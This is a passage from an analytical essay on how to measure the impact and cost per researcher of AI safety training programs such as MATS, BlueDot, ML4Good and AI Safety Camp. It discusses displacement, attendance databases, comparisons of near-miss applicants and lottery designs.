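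Outside donors may also disagree about whether to trust a large funder's private assessments. Kidd has argued that these assessments could be better than an independent study, because judging AI safety work takes technical knowledge and Coefficient Giving employs most of the grantmakers who have it. A critic replied that Coefficient Giving looks for the best available grants, which isn't the same as measuring what each program causes. Kidd then agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable, but thought it would be hard to hire one.

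### What a researcher costs in practice

Programs' published costs are hard to compare because they are based on different outcomes. The estimate of $12,000–30,000 per researcher for AI Safety Camp covers people who plausibly would not have joined the field without it, so it is fairly close to a removal effect. Arb Research also compared the camp with the Long-Term Future Fund's training grants to individuals. The camp's cost per researcher was similar or lower, even when Arb generously assumed that every grant produced a researcher who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. This comparison is useful to a funder choosing between the two, though some people need both.

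BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* implies a cost of either £7,500 or £1,400 per person, and both figures are misleading. The £7,500 figure leaves out the 85 people whose careers BlueDot says it accelerated, while the £1,400 figure counts them as if they would never have entered the field without the course.

Counting months of work avoids this problem. Suppose the 20 had each worked in the field for 12 months by the time of BlueDot's survey, and the 85 had each started six months sooner because of the course. The course had then added

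20 × 12 + 85 × 6 = 750 months

of work, at about £200 a month. About two-thirds of this came from acceleration. If everyone stayed for another five years, the 20 would add a further 1,200 months and the 85 would add nothing more. The best figure therefore depends on whether the funder cares mainly about the next two years or the next ten.

ML4Good's 2026 impact assessment is more open about its methods than most. ML4Good gave a response rate and a full cost per outcome, tried to allow for alumni who didn't reply, and chose its outcome measures before sending the survey. Its bootcamps cost about €30,000 each and take around 20 people, or roughly €1,500 a person. An extra researcher would cost €15,000 if one participant in ten entered the field only because of the bootcamp, and €75,000 if only one in 50 did. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

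Even a figure that is probably too favourable can help with some decisions. MATS treats its 2025 alumni survey as an upper bound on its impact, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. A funder could reject a program that looked too expensive even on a figure like this without further study, but a good result on the survey wouldn't be enough to justify a grant.

### When someone else would have taken the job

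The cost figures so far adjust for people who would have entered the field anyway, but not for displacement, which happens when an alumnus takes a post that someone equally good would have filled. If equally good candidates were available for half of the 70 researchers' posts, the three programs would have added only 35 researchers to the field, and the whole route would cost about $174,000 per extra researcher instead of $87,000.

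If displacement is equally common for every program, it raises all their costs by the same proportion and doesn't change their ranking. It does affect whether a funder should pay for training at all or instead fund new posts for people who are already trained.

Displacement is probably most common in junior research. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's shortages, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research programs in 2026. She thought senior mentors, experienced operations staff and grantmakers were scarcer than junior researchers. Kairos argued in April that the field now lacked generalists more than researchers. Alumni who found organisations are less likely to displace anyone, because they create jobs for other people.

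Employers know more than alumni do about whom they would have hired otherwise. 80,000 Hours reported 15 placements in which its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone it wasn't otherwise considering. This suggests that the employers had overlooked those people, but not that they would have hired someone worse. A program could ask managers who hire its alumni which other candidates reached the final round, and what the managers would have done if the alumnus hadn't applied. Long vacancies and repeated advertisements would also be signs that good candidates were scarce.

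A program can still be useful when its alumni displace other job candidates. Competitive fellowships have already screened the people they admit, which saves small employers time. Hiring managers could estimate what it would have cost them to find the same person without the program.

Getting people into jobs sooner, which is MATS's main aim, can also be valuable, but this too depends on who else is available. If a fellowship gets someone ready for a job six months sooner and the job would otherwise have stayed empty for that time, the field gains six months of work. If another candidate would have started on the same day, the field gains only to the extent that the fellow does the job better.

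### One record for each person

Every method of dividing credit requires knowing which programs each person attended. Talent Commons, a shared database that Kairos is building, could provide this information. Kairos is piloting it with organisations in the United States and expects to add many more. A notice on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists MATS, Horizon (a policy fellowship) and 80,000 Hours among the organisations it would connect, and Kairos' job listing *Head of Talent Operations* adds GovAI. According to another Kairos listing, *Contract Software Engineer*, participants will have their own dashboards, organisations will be able to search the data, and the database will import records from systems that many programs already use, such as Airtable. There is some demand for such a database. *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* (Akshyae, 2026) proposed a very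 similar tool, and a reader replied that Kairos was already testing one.

People can see everything on their profile, add to it and opt out at any time. These rules suit a tool that helps employers find candidates, but they could make the database less useful for evaluation. People who leave AI safety have little reason to stay in it, so it may gradually lose the alumni whom programs helped least. People who agree to hear from employers also haven't necessarily agreed to take part in research. Programs could ask for that permission separately on their application forms, and evaluators could use records without names. Since Kairos would control data about its own programs and their competitors, someone outside Kairos should do the analysis.

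Even a complete database wouldn't show what people would have done without a program. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* calls this question "The Golden Egg", the only project on its list for which Clay couldn't suggest a method.

Programs could start by reporting, in a common format, how many of their participants attended other programs. Coefficient Giving found that applicants to its careers fund monitored their outcomes in very different ways, and it is considering clearer shared standards. Under such a standard, a fellowship might report that 20 of its 30 participants worked full-time in AI safety 18 months later. It would also report that 8 of the 20 had attended another program before and 5 had attended one afterwards, including 2 who had done both. Other programs could therefore also claim credit for 11 of the 20 (8 + 5 − 2), leaving 9 whom only the fellowship could claim.

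### Comparing near-miss applicants across programs

To estimate removal effects, an evaluator also needs data on applicants who didn't get in. One option is a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above the admission threshold with those who scored just below it. If the two groups are otherwise similar, any large difference in their later careers is probably due to the program. Programs already have the scores, and an evaluator can usually find out online whether someone works in AI safety 18 months later. The evaluator should publish the method before seeing the data, and whoever looks up the careers shouldn't know which applicants got in.

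Some programs have no suitable threshold. About 600 applicants for summer 2026 reached the final stage of MATS on the basis of a score (MATS, 2026). Mentors then made about 120 offers, and another 63 people went on a waiting list. The clearest numerical threshold is around 600th place, but mentors almost never chose applicants near the bottom of the 600, so comparing applicants on either side of that threshold would show very little about the program. It would be better to compare the waiting list with the applicants who only just got an offer.

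These groups may be fairly similar, because applications are a poor guide to how fellows perform. In three earlier cohorts, application information explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, helped predict who got in but were almost unrelated to those ratings. An evaluator could compare applicants who were alike apart from their CodeSignal scores, though good coders may also find jobs more easily.

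Small cohorts are a bigger problem. Suppose 70% of people who narrowly get into a fellowship work in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 50% of near-miss applicants who attend no other program. A simple comparison would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and a full regression discontinuity analysis would need more. LASR takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA takes about 30. If each cohort provided ten people on each side of the threshold, an evaluation would need about ten cohorts, so programs would have to pool their data.

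The gap would also shrink if rejected applicants joined other programs, as happened with Head Start. If 40% of them attended an equally good fellowship elsewhere, the share of near-miss applicants working in AI safety would be

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%.

The gap would fall from 20 points to 12, and the evaluator would need about 250 people in each group.

With attendance records, the evaluator could estimate both effects. The 12-point gap is close to the effect of removing one fellowship while the others continue. Dividing it by 0.6, the share of near-miss applicants who attended no fellowship, gives 20 points, which is how much a fellowship helps someone who would otherwise attend none. This calculation assumes that the other fellowships are equally good. The records should also show who later reapplied to the same program, since some people rejected by MATS get in on a later attempt.

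Even a large near-miss comparison would measure a program's effect only on applicants near the threshold. Someone who has worked with ML4Good said that it runs each bootcamp mainly for the three best participants, who may often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The comparison would leave them out. The usual reply is that strong applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make less difference to them. Neither side has data on this. But if MATS wanted funding for 130 places instead of 120, the funder would need to know its effect on borderline applicants.

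### MATS's objections to a lottery

A lottery among borderline applicants would give stronger evidence than a near-miss comparison, but Kidd is reluctant to hold one. He thinks there may be only a few years before AI matches humans at most kinds of work, so every cohort matters and even slightly weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS cannot make them accept anyone else. He also thinks the results would take too long, because alumni usually produce their most important work 6 to 18 months after MATS.

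The harm a lottery would do to a cohort depends on how well mentors can tell borderline applicants apart, and the weak link between applications and later ratings suggests that they often can't. Eighteen months is also not very long for funders, given that Kairos's current grant lasts two years. If Kidd is right about how soon AI will advance, the results of a lottery held now might still come too late to change much. A comparison using past applicants avoids this problem, because many of them applied years ago, and it doesn't require mentors to accept anyone they didn't choose.

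Some people would also find it unfair to lose a place by chance at an important point in their career. One suggestion was to explain the lottery before people applied and give the losers a certificate saying they had qualified. This could make the lottery fairer and its results more informative. If employers valued the certificate as much as attending MATS, any remaining difference between winners and losers would come from the fellowship itself and not from its reputation.

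Kidd's concern about mentors is harder to answer, but a lottery could leave most of the choice to them. Each mentor could name two applicants they would be equally happy to take for their last place, and MATS could choose between them at random. If 50 mentors took part per cohort, two cohorts would give about 100 winners and 100 losers, enough to detect a gap of 20 points. Detecting a gap of 12 points would take five cohorts. With three cohorts a year, MATS could recruit all five in under two years and have the final results 18 months later.
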